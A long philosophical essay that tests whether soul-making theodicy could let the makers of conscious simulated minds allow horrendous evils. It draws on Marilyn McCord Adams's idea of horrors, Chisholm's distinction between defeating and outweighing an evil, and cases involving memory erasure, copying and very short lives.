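# Horrendous Evils and the Limits of Soul-Making Justifications for Created Minds

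## Soul-making, created minds and the argument to be tested

According to a soul-making justification, a creator may place the minds it makes in a world of real hardship, because only beings who face hardship can acquire courage and compassion. Theologians developed the idea to explain why a good God would make a world with so much suffering. Philosophers have since applied the same kind of reasoning to other creators, including people or machines that might one day run computer simulations with conscious inhabitants.

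The main difficulty is that the worst evils, such as torture, degradation and taking part in atrocity, may damage a life so badly that no gain in character makes up for them. If so, a creator cannot justify allowing them by pointing to the victim's growth. This raises the serious question of whether simulated inhabitants should have absolute protection from such evils, whatever their creators intend.

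### Theodicy and soul-making

A theodicy is an account of the reasons a good creator could have for allowing evil. Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, recounts that the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz coined the word in 1710 from the Greek for "God" and "justice". Theodicies address the old problem that an all-powerful God could prevent evil and a perfectly good one would want to, yet there is plenty of evil. Earp, in *God and the problem of evil*, credits the philosopher Alvin Plantinga with showing that God and evil could exist together, since a good God would have to allow evil if ultimate goodness somehow required it. This helps a little, but a bare possibility may not console a doubter, who wants the kind of reason soul-making is meant to provide, a positive one for thinking that evil as we know it fits with a good God.

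The idea goes back to Irenaeus, a second-century Christian theologian who taught that God creates human beings in two stages. They begin in the "image" of God, as persons, and must grow into God's "likeness" through their own free choices, with a real possibility of choosing badly. The philosopher of religion John Hick revived this picture in his book *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), taking the phrase "soul-making" from the poet John Keats. In *Extract 1*, Hick denies that Christianity ever saw the world as a paradise with the most pleasure and the least pain. He describes it as a place where free beings grapple with the tasks and challenges of a common environment and may in this way become "children of God". He thought that if no one could ever come to harm, people would be unable to help or hurt one another and so would have no moral choices to make. He also held that goodness won by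 overcoming temptation is worth more than innocence given at the start.

Much of this still applies without the theology. A creator makes a mind, the mind undergoes hardship, and a gain in its own character is supposed to justify the hardship. The creator could be a programmer.

### Simulated inhabitants and why consciousness matters

A created mind is a mind that another agent deliberately brought into existence. A simulated inhabitant is a created mind that lives inside a computed world. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, defines a virtual world as an interactive, computer-generated environment, and notes that people tend to call the larger ones "simulations". A simulated inhabitant's mind is part of the computation, whereas someone wearing a headset has a brain outside the virtual world. Simulated inhabitants also differ greatly from the characters in present video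 games. As Chalmers remarks in the Future of Life Institute's 2022 interview *David Chalmers on Reality+*, very simple algorithms run those characters, and most people would say that they are not conscious and that players do them no wrong by shooting them.

In *Reality+* (2022), the book that the précis summarises, Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that wants to know how human beings react to torture. It builds simulated humans with fully functioning simulated brains and tortures them inside the simulation. Chalmers thinks the natural view is that this is morally horrific if the victims are conscious and suffer, but perhaps acceptable if they have no experience at all.

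This verdict rests on a view about moral status. A being has moral status when others have to consider its welfare in deciding what to do. Chalmers holds that consciousness confers moral status, and that a thing that never has any capacity for consciousness has none. He supports this view with a variant of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill one conscious human, and the driver can divert it so that it kills five "zombies", creatures that closely resemble humans but have no inner life. Most of the people he has polled would divert it. Since he also argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original, he concludes that simulated humans would matter as much as we do, and that it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one ordinary person. He asks readers who find this absurd to imagine that we are the simulated ones.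 If our simulators killed five of us to save one of their own, their power to do so would not make it right.

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to count morally, whereas Chalmers would grant full moral status to a conscious being that feels no pleasure or pain. The disagreement doesn't matter for torture, because the victim is conscious and also suffers.

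So the question about soul-making has to assume that simulated inhabitants are conscious. Without the assumption there would be nothing to ask, since the worst evils are those that threaten to make a life bad for the one who lives it, and nothing is good or bad for a thing with no experience. With it, one easy way out closes. A creator cannot reply that the torture is "only simulated", because the pain is real pain. (Chalmers would go further and say that objects and events in virtual worlds are themselves real, but the point about pain does not depend on that.)

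Some doubt that the assumption could ever come true. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, criticises Chalmers's arguments from perfect brain simulation. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, reports that Godfrey-Smith suspects felt experience depends on biological processes that a computer would only represent. Chalmers replies that a computer running the simulation has real dynamics of its own, because its parts affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons. He accepts that the biological view is a serious possibility. If his own view is also a serious possibility, then so is a conscious simulation.

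The case is still hypothetical. The best available figures on timing come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad 2025), which surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in February and March 2025. It defined "digital minds" as computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience, and told participants to count only those whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. The median estimates were 90% that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will at some point create one. The medians by date were as follows.

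| Digital minds created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

These estimates are uncertain. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important, though they also cite a larger survey in which both AI researchers and members of the US public gave 2050 as the median date for a 50% chance of AI systems with subjective experience. The estimates also cover more than simulated inhabitants. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to support experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems, which need not live in a simulated world. The table is therefore better read as an upper limit for humanlike inhabitants of computed worlds. There is still some reason to think about such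 inhabitants early. Assuming the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median estimate was that the combined welfare capacity of digital minds would match that of a billion humans within five years.

### From gods to the makers of simulations

Theodicy enters the debate about simulations through the possibility that we might be living in one. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, argues that our simulator would be a god relative to us, having launched our world from outside it, and that we can judge this god by the world it made. That world contains tooth decay and the Holocaust, so the simulator either cannot prevent such things or prefers not to. Schwitzgebel finds the second more likely, since anyone able to build a world can probably also adjust it, for example by giving Hitler a discreet heart attack. He adds that creators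 owe their creatures benevolence because they are responsible for their creatures' existence and for how happy or miserable they are. He considers the soul-making reply but finds it unconvincing, because someone who did not already assume that the world's maker is good would be unlikely to conclude that every agony in it builds a soul.

Chalmers answers that this is the old problem of evil, extended "from gods to creators more generally". A defender of the simulator can give the familiar replies, for instance that the good in our world outweighs the evil, so creating it was better than not creating it. Chalmers thinks such replies are "about as convincing or unconvincing" for a simulator as for God. He suspects that if our world has a creator, that creator is at best morally imperfect.

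Gualeni takes the benevolent simulator more seriously. He supposes that a civilisation able to simulate universes would probably also have advanced morally and would respect the autonomy and integrity of artificial beings. He then asks why a world made by such people would contain suffering. His answer depends heavily on whether the creators knew and controlled everything or could not foresee or correct the course of their simulation. He also observes that software developers decide far more about the beings they make, and about those beings' surroundings, than parents do about a child, which seems to make a developer's excuses weaker than a parent's.

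All these writers reason from the evils we find around us to the character of whoever might have made us. People who may come to run simulations themselves would reason in the other direction, from what would justify a creator to what they may do. Any reason that would excuse a creator after the fact would also permit one in advance. If God may allow a woman's torture because she needed it for her character, a programmer who could truthfully give the same reason would seem to have permission to allow it too. A successful theodicy would therefore also justify programmers in allowing such evils, at least where it relies on goods that they can also provide.

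### The argument in five steps

The argument against such a licence runs as follows.

1. Some evils give reason to doubt that a life containing them can be good for the one who lives it.
2. No growth in character, and no other good that a finite creator can supply, defeats these evils.
3. A creator may therefore not impose them, or knowingly allow them, for the sake of such goods.
4. The creator's good intentions do not change this.
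5. Protections for created minds should therefore ban these evils absolutely.

The evils in step 1 are what the philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams called horrendous evils, or horrors. She defined the term in roughly the words used there and applied it to committing such evils as well as suffering them. Step 1 is only the claim that these evils give a reason for doubt, so a survivor of torture who finds her life good is not a counterexample.

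"Defeat" in step 2 is a technical term. An evil is defeated when it is a necessary part of a whole that is at least as good as the whole would be without it. The fear a person masters in a brave act is a plausible example, because the act would not be brave without it. Balancing off is weaker, requiring only that a separate good outweigh the evil, as a good holiday might outweigh the flu that came before it. The word "finite" also matters, because religious writers can appeal to goods that only God could give, while a simulator could perhaps provide a pleasant afterlife on another server but not an infinite good.

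Step 3 moves from what is good for someone to what a creator may do, and this requires a moral principle that not everybody accepts. Someone who adds up good and evil across all lives will say that enough happiness elsewhere can justify one ruined life. Chalmers gives the simulator's defender a reply of this kind, and his intelligence agency would reason the same way, since it tortures its victims for information that benefits other people. A soul-making creator has a better case than the agency because the promised benefit goes to the one who suffers. Step 4 is aimed at this creator, who means well by its victims.

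Step 5 does not follow even if steps 1 to 4 are all true. An absolute ban is a prohibition that no purpose, benefit or number of beneficiaries can override, but the first four steps exclude only one kind of purpose, the pursuit of character and other goods that a creator might add to the world. Suppose an operator can stop the massacre of a thousand simulated inhabitants only by leaving one of them in a torturer's hands. The first four steps do not exclude her purpose, because she is trying to prevent a massacre rather than improve anybody. Someone could accept those steps and still think that she may do it, or hold a threshold view, on which the prohibition stands until the consequences of keeping it become catastrophic.

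Risk is a further difficulty for step 3, which concerns horrors that a creator imposes or knowingly allows. Gualeni's less powerful creators know only that their world might come to contain horrors. If the ban covers every chance of a horror, it forbids starting any world whose inhabitants are free to hurt one another, and it would seem to forbid having children too. A ban that covers only horrors the creator foresees is much easier to defend. Nick Bostrom, who made the best-known argument that we may be simulated, considered whether advanced civilisations might prohibit simulations of their own ancestors because of the suffering involved. As Gualeni notes, he quickly set the idea aside, saying it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral. That may be right, but anyone who starts a faithful simulation of the twentieth century knows that it will include the Holocaust, so even the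 narrower ban would forbid it.

Finally, a protection is a rule that somebody has to write and apply. Steps 1 to 4 assume a conscious victim and an evil recognisable as a horror. People enforcing a rule would have to judge from outside which systems are conscious, and they would meet cases that human law has never had to settle. For example, Schwitzgebel imagines a simulator that rewinds its world to a save point, changes a few things and restarts it. Steps 1 to 4 do not settle whether a torture rewound in this way still counts against the victim's life.

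## What makes an evil horrendous

The first step of the argument relies on Adams's definition of a horrendous evil in *Horrendous Evil and the Goodness of God* (1989). An evil is horrendous in her sense if a person's doing or suffering it gives prima facie reason to doubt that their life, with that evil in it, can be a great good to them on the whole. Her 1999 book of almost the same title keeps this definition, which Davies (2001) quotes and discusses in his review, *Adams, Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God*.

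Her examples include torture meant to break down a personality, child abuse, slow starvation, the Nazi death camps, betraying one's deepest loyalties, and having to choose which of one's children terrorists will kill. She also includes unintentionally causing a loved one's death. In a later chapter of McBrayer and Howard-Snyder's *The Blackwell Companion to the Problem of Evil* (2013), she adds more "domestic" horrors, such as severe depression, schizophrenia, Alzheimer's disease, school bullying, and dishonest workplaces that draw employees into betraying their values.

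The longer list makes an absolute ban on horrors harder to defend. Most people would agree that a creator may not build a torture chamber for its inhabitants, but far fewer would forbid it from building a world with old age and playgrounds, even though these can also lead to horrors.

### The parts of the definition

Adams thinks that a guard who tortures a prisoner takes part in a horror, just as the prisoner does, because such an act can ruin the guard's own life, whatever the guard deserves.

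A prima facie reason holds unless something else overturns it. Stewart Sutherland, who commented on Adams's paper when she presented it, worried about what overturning it would involve. According to Oxford University Press's discussion questions on the exchange, he used a scene that Tolstoy witnessed to argue that defeating a horror might require a problematic shift in moral perception. Presumably he feared that we would have to stop seeing the evil as an outrage. Adams replied that this does not follow. Even if some great good makes the victim's life worthwhile after all, the evil was still horrendous, unjust and as bad as it seemed. This matters for a creator, who has to decide before the life is over and so cannot wait to see how it turns out before judging whether the treatment is a horror.

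A life can be worth living without being a "great good", so an evil that reduces a wonderful life to a barely decent one could meet the definition even if the person never regretted being born. But Adams does not keep the two standards separate. In her chapter for McBrayer and Howard-Snyder, she writes that horrors give reason to doubt whether the participant's life can be "worth living", a test fewer evils would meet. Someone drafting a ban would have to choose between the two standards, and the narrower one seems easier to defend.

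The definition also concerns what is good *to the person* over their whole life. Adams distinguishes God's success in producing a good world from God's goodness to each individual in it. She asks whether a truck driver who has accidentally run over his beloved child could be consoled by learning that the death was a necessary part of the best world available. She thinks not, and it is hard to disagree. For Adams, a person's whole life includes life after death. A simulated inhabitant's life lasts as long as somebody keeps the program running, so the creator controls the length of the life by which we are supposed to judge the evil.

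### Three descriptions of the same evils

Vitale (2012), in *Horrendous Evils and the Ethical Perfection of God*, finds three descriptions of horrors in Adams's work:

1. They give prima facie reason to believe that the participant's life cannot be a great good to that person on the whole.
2. They are prima facie life-ruining, in the sense that they appear to destroy the positive meaning of the person's life.
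3. They are so bad that nothing in our power, and no package of created goods, could balance them off or defeat them.

Vitale's wording of the definition is slightly stronger than the one Davies quotes from the same page of the book, because it requires a reason to believe that the victim's life cannot be good, rather than just a reason to doubt that it can. The weaker wording is better to work with, because a creator who has good reason to doubt that a victim's life can be good already has something to justify.

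Describing horrors in terms of meaning explains where the doubt comes from. Adams calls people "meaning-makers" because they adopt goals, take on social roles and try to fit what happens to them into some kind of life plan. Depression can stop them from doing this by making nothing seem worth having. External events can too, as when companies clear the jungle on which an Amazonian people's whole way of life depends. *Evil and the Limits of Theology* (Kilby, 2003) contrasts horrors with ordinary misfortunes. A person may need many good things to make up for a misfortune, but a horror appears to swallow whatever value the rest of their life had.

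Vitale thinks Adams gives little support for the claim that no created goods could make up for a horror. He offers Helen Keller as a counterexample. A childhood illness left her permanently deaf and blind, which he counts as a horror under the other two descriptions, yet she overcame it and led an exemplary life. Whether or not he is right, there is good reason to keep this claim out of the definition. Step 2 of the argument against soul-making is that no good a finite creator can supply defeats a horror. If "horror" meant an evil that no such good could defeat, step 2 would be true by definition, and a defender of soul-making could reply that there are no horrors. It is better to identify horrors by the doubt they raise and then ask what could defeat them.

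Pruss (2022) objects to Adams's use of doubt to define horrendous evils. He imagines a reliable oracle who announces that if anyone tells you something in French today, your life has no meaning. Someone then tells you a very minor lie in French. The lie gives you reason to doubt that your life is a great good, so Adams would apparently have to call it a horror, though the same lie in English would be harmless. A minor truth in French would raise the same doubt, yet it isn't an evil. Pruss suggests that Adams should treat the impact itself, such as the belief that one's life is meaningless, as the evil that needs defeating.

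Pruss also tries leaving out the doubt and calling an evil horrendous if it makes a person's life fall short of being a great good. But if Alice's life is barely a great good, one mosquito bite could make it fall short, and the bite would then count as horrendous. He ends up with the admittedly unrigorous definition "Really bad evils".

Adams's definition seems able to handle these examples with two added conditions. The French lie only gives evidence about the worth of a life, whereas torture damages the life itself, so we can require that the doubt come from what the evil does to the person. The mosquito bite does some damage, but it matters only because Alice's life was already so close to the line, so we can also require that the damage be severe in itself. The definition then gives sensible answers in Pruss's cases. However, "severe in itself" is vague, and adding it moves the definition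 somewhat closer to "really bad evils".

### Objective, but relative to the person

Sutherland also read Adams's test as first-person, so that an evil would be horrendous if it gave the participants reason to doubt the worth of their own lives. The phrase "one's life" in the 1989 definition suggests this reading. Adams replied that she had not intended it and restated the definition so that a horror gives *everyone*, not only the participant, prima facie reason to doubt the worth of the participant's life.

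Another of Pruss's examples shows why the difference matters. Suppose someone is fully convinced of the absurd view that suffering is always good. No suffering would give this person what they would see as a reason to doubt that their life was good, so on the first-person reading they could never suffer a horror. On that reading, a creator could prevent horrors by making inhabitants who hold the absurd view. On Adams's restated definition, these inhabitants could still suffer horrors, because the rest of us would have the reason for doubt that they cannot see. Pruss thinks a similar problem arises for onlookers, who can have absurd views too. That is true of actual onlookers, so "everyone" has to mean everyone who judges the case sensibly.

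Adams calls the test "objective, but relative to individuals". People differ in strength, so "one bears easily what crushes another". These differences are objective, just as it is objectively true that penicillin is dangerous to someone with an allergy. Vitale distinguishes this from a second sense in which the test is relative to the person, which is that a person's own view of whether their life is worth living deserves serious weight. Adams gives this view weight but doesn't treat it as final. She mentions habitual complainers, who can make the worst of a good situation, but also the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who astonished a friend by declaring on his deathbed that he had had a wonderful life.

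In her later book *Christ and Horrors*, which a reader quotes in reply to Pruss, Adams adds that what counts as horrendous may vary somewhat between societies, because people find part of their meaning in social symbols and roles. A creator who designs both the people and their society would therefore greatly influence which evils are horrors there. If a creator made people who were unharmed by years of solitary confinement, confining them would not be a horror, which seems right. But they would have to be unharmed in fact, not merely trained to report that they were fine.

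### Pointless suffering, pain, affliction and atrocity

Whether an evil is horrendous depends on what it does to somebody's life. This is easy to confuse with whether the evil is pointless, which depends on what it is needed for. *Animal Pain and the Evidential Problem of Natural Evil* recounts the standard example of pointless suffering, the philosopher William Rowe's case of a fawn that dies slowly and in agony in a forest fire. The case troubles believers because no good appears to come of the fawn's suffering. A stubbed toe may be pointless without being a horror, and torture is a horror even though it may serve a purpose, as in Vitale's example of a dictator who ends a long war by publicly torturing a few people.

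Vitale adds that we know horrors happen, even though we do not know whether any actual evil is pointless. This helps critics of soul-making considerably, because a defender can always say that an apparently pointless evil has a purpose we cannot see, and a critic who relies on horrors need not deny it.

Horrors also differ from intense pain. A dentist's drill may hurt a great deal without giving anyone reason to doubt the worth of the patient's life, while Alzheimer's disease can destroy a person's mind with little physical pain. Davies asks why horrors should be special, since one might say that any evil counts against God's goodness. The dentistry example suggests an answer. Any evil may count against the goodness of a perfect being, but almost everyone accepts that people may cause some pain for a good enough reason. By contrast, Vitale reports a widespread and strong intuition that intentionally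 causing horrors is absolutely, or almost absolutely, wrong. Any rule for imperfect creators therefore needs to distinguish horrors from other evils.

The concept closest to a horror is probably what the philosopher Simone Weil called affliction. In passages that Vitale quotes, she wrote that affliction deprives people of their personality and "turns them into things", so that they will never again believe that they are anyone. Weil was surprised that affliction can seize the souls of innocent victims, but not that criminals torture and enslave innocent people. Vitale suggests that affliction is a kind of horror, which seems right, but a person can suffer a horror without affliction. Affliction is a condition that a victim actually ends up in, whereas a horror is an evil that gives reason to fear for the victim's life as a whole. A prisoner who comes through torture with his sense of himself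 intact has therefore suffered a horror but escaped affliction.

An atrocity, in the ordinary sense, is a terrible wrong that some people do to others, but a horror needs no wrongdoer. In *Horrendous-Difference Disabilities, Resurrected Saints, and the Beatific Vision*, Williams (2018) imagines a woman called Sally who develops bipolar disorder at 19 and has no access to medicine or support that might help her. She loses a close friend because of her symptoms and remains cut off from her family and everyone else for the rest of her life. On Williams's account she has suffered a horror, though no one set out to harm her. This would be a natural evil in our world, but the label fits less well in a computed world, where somebody either put the illness there or chose the rules that produced it.

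### Five test cases

Adams wrote about human beings in a world she believed God had made. The following cases test how well her definition works for minds whose makers can edit, shorten and copy their lives.

Suppose a simulated woman feels ten seconds of extreme pain and then carries on as before, with no injury or lasting distress. The pain is bad, and causing it for fun would be cruel. But if she has a long and happy life, those ten seconds hardly give reason to doubt that her life is a great good to her, so they are not a horrendous evil.

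This answer is harder to accept the longer the pain lasts. Suppose her creator tortures her for a month and then erases every trace of it from her mind. Her friendships, plans and sense of herself are intact, so the month has not destroyed the meaning of her life. Adams's definition might still count the month as horrendous, because "everyone" includes onlookers, and one who knows about the month may doubt that her life is a great good even though she does not. But another sensible onlooker could say that eighty good years and one forgotten month still make a very good life. The definition leaves the case open, and a creator who can erase memories would have a reason to decide that the month was not horrendous.

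Adams's own list of horrendous evils includes a parent who kills a child by accident. In her chapter for McBrayer and Howard-Snyder, she describes a father who, without any negligence, runs over his beloved little son. He reasonably wonders who he can be now, and how he can do more than survive. The definition clearly and rightly covers him.

The example also shows that a horror is a kind of harm that may or may not involve a wrong. A creator who arranged the accident to teach the father humility would have done something monstrous. If the creator instead gave people cars, knowing that someone would eventually have such an accident, they would be exposed to the same horror, but it is much less obvious that the creator would have wronged anyone. The definition doesn't distinguish these cases, because the father's life is in the same state in both.

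**A mind that feels pain but cannot reflect on its life.** Adams holds that people can suffer horrors only as actual or potential meaning-makers. *Disability and the Theodicy of Defeat* (Timpe and Cobb, 2017) explains that she ties meaning-making to self-consciousness and "transtemporal psychic unity", roughly the ability to connect one's past, present and future as one life. Children qualify because they can be expected to develop these powers. People whom Adams calls "severely brain deficient" do not, although she accepts that they can suffer other evils. A reader who defended her against Pruss conceded that small children cannot suffer horrors either, but Adams's view does not require that concession.

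Two replies would widen the class of possible victims. Williams denies that victims must be aware of a horror when it happens. If there is life after death, they may come to understand it later, and he thinks requiring awareness at the time partly reflects a bias towards what is near in time. Timpe and Cobb suggest that God might heal people with severe cognitive impairments after death so that they could make sense of their earlier lives. If so, every human being is a potential meaning-maker.

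Neither reply transfers easily to a created mind, because its maker may never intend to give it the missing powers. If the mind counts as a potential meaning-maker because a programmer could in principle add them, then so does almost any mind that feels, even if no one ever adds them. It would be simpler to say that the mind matters because of what it feels now.

The restriction to meaning-makers also has the perverse result that a creator could build a mind that feels agony but understands none of it, and nothing the creator then did to that mind would count as a horror. *Evil, Meaning and Meaning-Makers* (2010) considers evils that destroy their victims' capacity to make meaning. Adams can count these as horrors because the victims had the capacity when the evil began, but a mind built without the capacity doesn't meet that condition.

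**Ten minutes of torment.** Imagine a simulated person who begins life as a fully formed adult, suffers torment for ten minutes, and then ceases to exist when the creator ends the program. The shortness of this life complicates the case, even though the life contains nothing good at all and so may look like the clearest horror of the five. No ten-minute life is likely to be a great good to anyone, even a pleasant one, so we would have reason for doubt even without the torment. If the same person had lived for ten minutes with a mild headache, we would still doubt that the life was a great good, but not because of the headache.

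The two conditions used to answer Pruss also help here. The torment does severe damage in itself, and it turns a life that would have been merely short into one that was bad for the person who lived it, so it can count as a horror under the definition. However, the creator could avoid that verdict by letting the program run for fifty more years, in which the person is happy and never thinks about the torment again. The case would then be a longer version of the brief pain with no after-effect. The ten minutes of torment may no longer count as a horror, even though they are just as bad as before.

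Suppose a creator copies a simulated person, then tortures one copy for the rest of its life and lets the other live happily. If the copies are two people from the moment they separate, the tortured copy has suffered a horror, and the other's happiness is a good to somebody else. But someone might hold that they are one person with two streams of experience. "Life on the whole" would then seem to include both streams, and a creator could run a happy duplicate beside every victim and claim that each person's life was good overall.

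Adams's distinction between goodness to the world and goodness to individuals does not rule this out, because it applies only after we have decided how many individuals there are. But she also holds, as Timpe and Cobb explain, that people must be able to recognise and take up at least some of the positive meanings in their lives, and that an objective connection to some good is not enough. The tortured copy has no access to anything in the other copy's life, so even if the two were the same person, the happy years would do nothing for the one in pain. It is therefore sensible to judge each continuous stream of experience separately.

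### Protection that does not depend on a whole life

In several of these cases, the definition gives too little protection because whether an evil counts as horrendous depends on its place in a whole life. A creator can change that place without making the evil any less bad while it lasts, for example by lengthening the life or erasing the memory. The definition also gives no protection to a mind that cannot think of its life as a whole.

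It seems better to keep Adams's definition of horror, with the conditions that the damage be severe and come from the evil itself, and to recognise torment as a separate evil. Torment is suffering so extreme that, while it lasts, it crowds out nearly everything else in the sufferer's experience. It is bad for any mind that can feel it, however long that mind lives and whatever it later remembers. Another repair would be to widen "horror" to cover all extreme suffering, but that would lose what is distinctive about Adams's idea and bring back the confusion between horrors and pain. Many horrors involve torment, but the father who killed his son may live with a horror for decades without being in torment for most of that time.

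Soul-making is a poor justification for torment in exactly the cases that Adams's definition misses. A mind that cannot reflect has no character to build, someone who exists for ten minutes has no time to build one, and a mind keeps nothing from a lesson that its creator erases. A creator who torments these minds would have to appeal to some other purpose, such as knowledge or the good of other people, and the argument about horrors does not by itself rule that out. A rule against torment also could not simply copy a rule against horrors, because it should allow a surgeon to operate without anaesthetic when that is the only way to save a patient's life, even though the operation may cause torment.

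## Outweighing an evil and defeating it

Calling an evil a horror leaves open whether anything could make up for it. Adams borrowed the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm's distinction between balancing off an evil and defeating it.

Balancing off an evil works by addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* explains that we can give the good parts of a situation positive numbers and the bad parts negative ones, and that the value of the whole is sometimes just their sum. The good part does not need the bad one, so a holiday that makes up for a bout of flu would have been just as good without the flu. Bell (2016), in *Horrendous Evils and the Problem of Representation*, quotes Chisholm's remark that we may still "regret or resent" an evil that a larger whole merely balances off.

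Defeat depends on how the parts of a whole fit together. One of Chisholm's examples is the pain people feel at their own wrongdoing. The pain is bad, but it is a fitting response to what they did, so the state of being pained by one's own wrongdoing may be less bad than the pain alone. It may even be good, though it contains no separate pleasure to cancel the pain. Adams gives the example of a small patch of colour that can look ugly by itself but belong to a beautiful painting that would be worse without it.

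Vitale gives the formal condition. A whole defeats a horror if

1. the horror, or something equally bad, is logically indispensable to that whole, and
2. the whole is good, and at least as good as it would be if the horror's "neutral negation" took its place.

The neutral negation of a horror is simply its not happening, which counts as neither good nor bad.

The first condition is demanding. Floyd (2019), in *Organic Unities*, follows G. E. Moore in distinguishing a part of a good whole from a means to a good end. A means only causes its end, so the end could exist without it, whereas a whole cannot exist without its parts. Chisholm thought that God could not justify evils as means, because an omnipotent being could produce the same good another way. A simulator is less powerful but faces much the same difficulty, because it can often write the result it wants directly into the program.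 If it wants an inhabitant to know how to set a broken leg, it can give her the knowledge without breaking anyone's leg.

### A worked example

Suppose a simulated woman's life contains goods worth 80 and a horror worth −100, and her creator later gives her happiness worth 500.

| Life | Earlier goods | Horror | Later happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the horror, before any later happiness | 80 | −100 | 0 | −20 |
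| With the horror and the later happiness | 80 | −100 | 500 | 480 |
| With the later happiness but no horror | 80 | 0 | 500 | 580 |

The later happiness turns a bad life into a very good one, so it outweighs the horror. It does not defeat the horror, because the same life without the horror would be better by 100.

Chisholm's own definition, which Lemos (1994) sets out in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, gives the same result. A whole defeats some of an evil's badness only if the evil is worse than the whole and no good part of the whole, except one within the evil, is better than the whole. The life worth 480 fails this test because the later happiness, worth 500, is better than the whole life.

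Whether outweighing is enough depends on what we want to know. If we ask whether the woman's life is good for her, 480 may be a perfectly satisfactory answer. If we ask why her creator allowed the horror, it is no answer at all, because the creator could have given her 580. Defeat could supply a reason, but strictly the life with the horror would have to be better than the life without it, since a creator who gets 580 either way has no reason to choose the horror. (Preventing something worse would be a different kind of reason.)

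The arithmetic assumes that every good and evil belongs on one scale, where enough ordinary happiness can outweigh any horror. Adams denies that there is such a scale. The arithmetic also assumes that the earlier goods survive intact, although a horror may spoil them, as when a betrayal ruins the memory of a friendship. And it leaves out the order of events. Floyd reports that Franz Brentano, on whom Chisholm drew, thought it better for things to improve than to decline even when the total is the same. A life that recovers from a horror might therefore have extra value because it improves, though a life can also improve without starting from a horror.

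The most important assumption is that the 500 does not depend on the horror. Suppose the woman owes her later happiness to a man she met in a survivors' group. Without the horror she would not have met him there, so we could not delete the −100 and keep the rest. But the creator could have introduced the couple some other way, so the marriage does not defeat the horror either.

Defeating the horror would require a different kind of value. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, sets out Moore's view that a thing's value is the sum of the values of its parts plus a further value that it has "as a whole". For the woman's life to reach 580 with the horror in it, the way the horror fits into her life would have to contribute 100. A contribution of 40 would only mitigate the horror, Zimmerman's word for partial defeat, and would leave her 60 worse off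 than if it had never happened.

It is far from clear that any horror makes such a contribution. In the example of remorse, the whole defeats the pain of remorse, not the wrongdoing the person regrets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the wrongdoing isn't part of the whole, because people can feel remorse for things they only imagine they did. Moore takes a similar view in *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He accepts that the right attitude towards an evil can be valuable, but he sees no reason to think the total is ever positively good when the evil really exists. Much of the attitude's value would remain if the evil were imaginary.

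Zimmerman goes further and doubts that even the standard examples involve wholes whose value differs from the sum of their parts. *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil* examines three objections to such wholes, including the charge that the idea is incoherent, and rejects them all. If sceptics such as Zimmerman are right, nothing defeats a horror in Chisholm's sense, and a creator can at most outweigh it. Chisholm himself thought that defeat showed how God and evil could coexist, but that a wise theodicist would say he doesn't know whether anything defeats the world's actual evils.

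### Good for the world and good for each person

The value in these definitions is impersonal, meaning that it concerns how good the world is. Zimmerman points out that this can differ from how well someone's life goes. Taking pleasure in another person's pain may make the world worse and still make life better for the person who enjoys it. The opposite case matters more for horrors. A ruined life might contribute to a better world, as a tragic death contributes to a good novel, without being any better for the person who lives it.

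Adams therefore requires the good to defeat the horror within the participant's own life. She asks whether a mother who has eaten her own baby would stop wishing she had never been born if she learned that her act was part of a perfect world order. She also considers whether punishment restores the balance. If a torturer's victim broke down and betrayed her friends, torturing the torturer in return gives the victim no more reason to think her life worthwhile, and it gives reason to doubt that the torturer's life is worthwhile too. Adams thinks that such global reasons make matters worse, because they suggest that whoever runs the world is indifferent to the people in it.

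Adams adapts a device from the political philosopher John Rawls to test whether life in a given world is a good bet. She imagines people who have not yet entered any world and are considering several, each with its own manager. They know what happens in each world but not whose life they would have there. Adams thinks the rational choice would be to stay out of any world whose all-powerful and all-knowing manager leaves horrors undefeated in the lives of the people who take part in them.

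That seems too strong if they are only weighing the odds. In a world of a million people, where one life is worth −20 and each of the others is worth 580, the average is 579.9994. Someone might reasonably accept this risk, just as people accept a small risk of dreadful injury when they get into a car. The test works better as a comparison between worlds. If the same manager could offer a world with the same goods and no undefeated horrors, everyone choosing blind would prefer that world, however rare the horrors in the other. Unless some of those goods depend on the horrors, an all-powerful manager could offer such a world. A simulator often could too, for instance by capping the intensity of pain its inhabitants can feel.

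### Why it might take God to defeat a horror

Adams holds that horrors are incommensurate with ordinary goods, so no amount of pleasure, beauty, creative work or human love could balance one off, let alone defeat it. But in Christian belief God is the greatest conceivable good, and intimacy with God is incommensurate with ordinary goods and evils. Seeing God face to face after death would therefore "engulf" even a horror, and this engulfing is Adams's counterpart to balancing off.

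She thinks engulfing alone would probably make victims' lives a great good to them. But people also look for meaning in what happens to them, so she expects God to go on to defeat the horror by making it part of the victim's relationship with him. She sketches several ways this might happen. Victims might find that their suffering lets them identify with Christ, who suffered a horror on the cross. God might thank them for what they went through, as the medieval mystic Julian of Norwich described, and his gratitude might bring them unending joy. Or the suffering might turn out to have been a dim vision of God's inner life, which they would not want to have missed.

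Bell recounts an analogy that Adams uses elsewhere. Two soldiers become friends in the trenches of the First World War. Neither would have enlisted if he had known what was coming, but their friendship is so bound up with the war that afterwards neither would wish the experience away.

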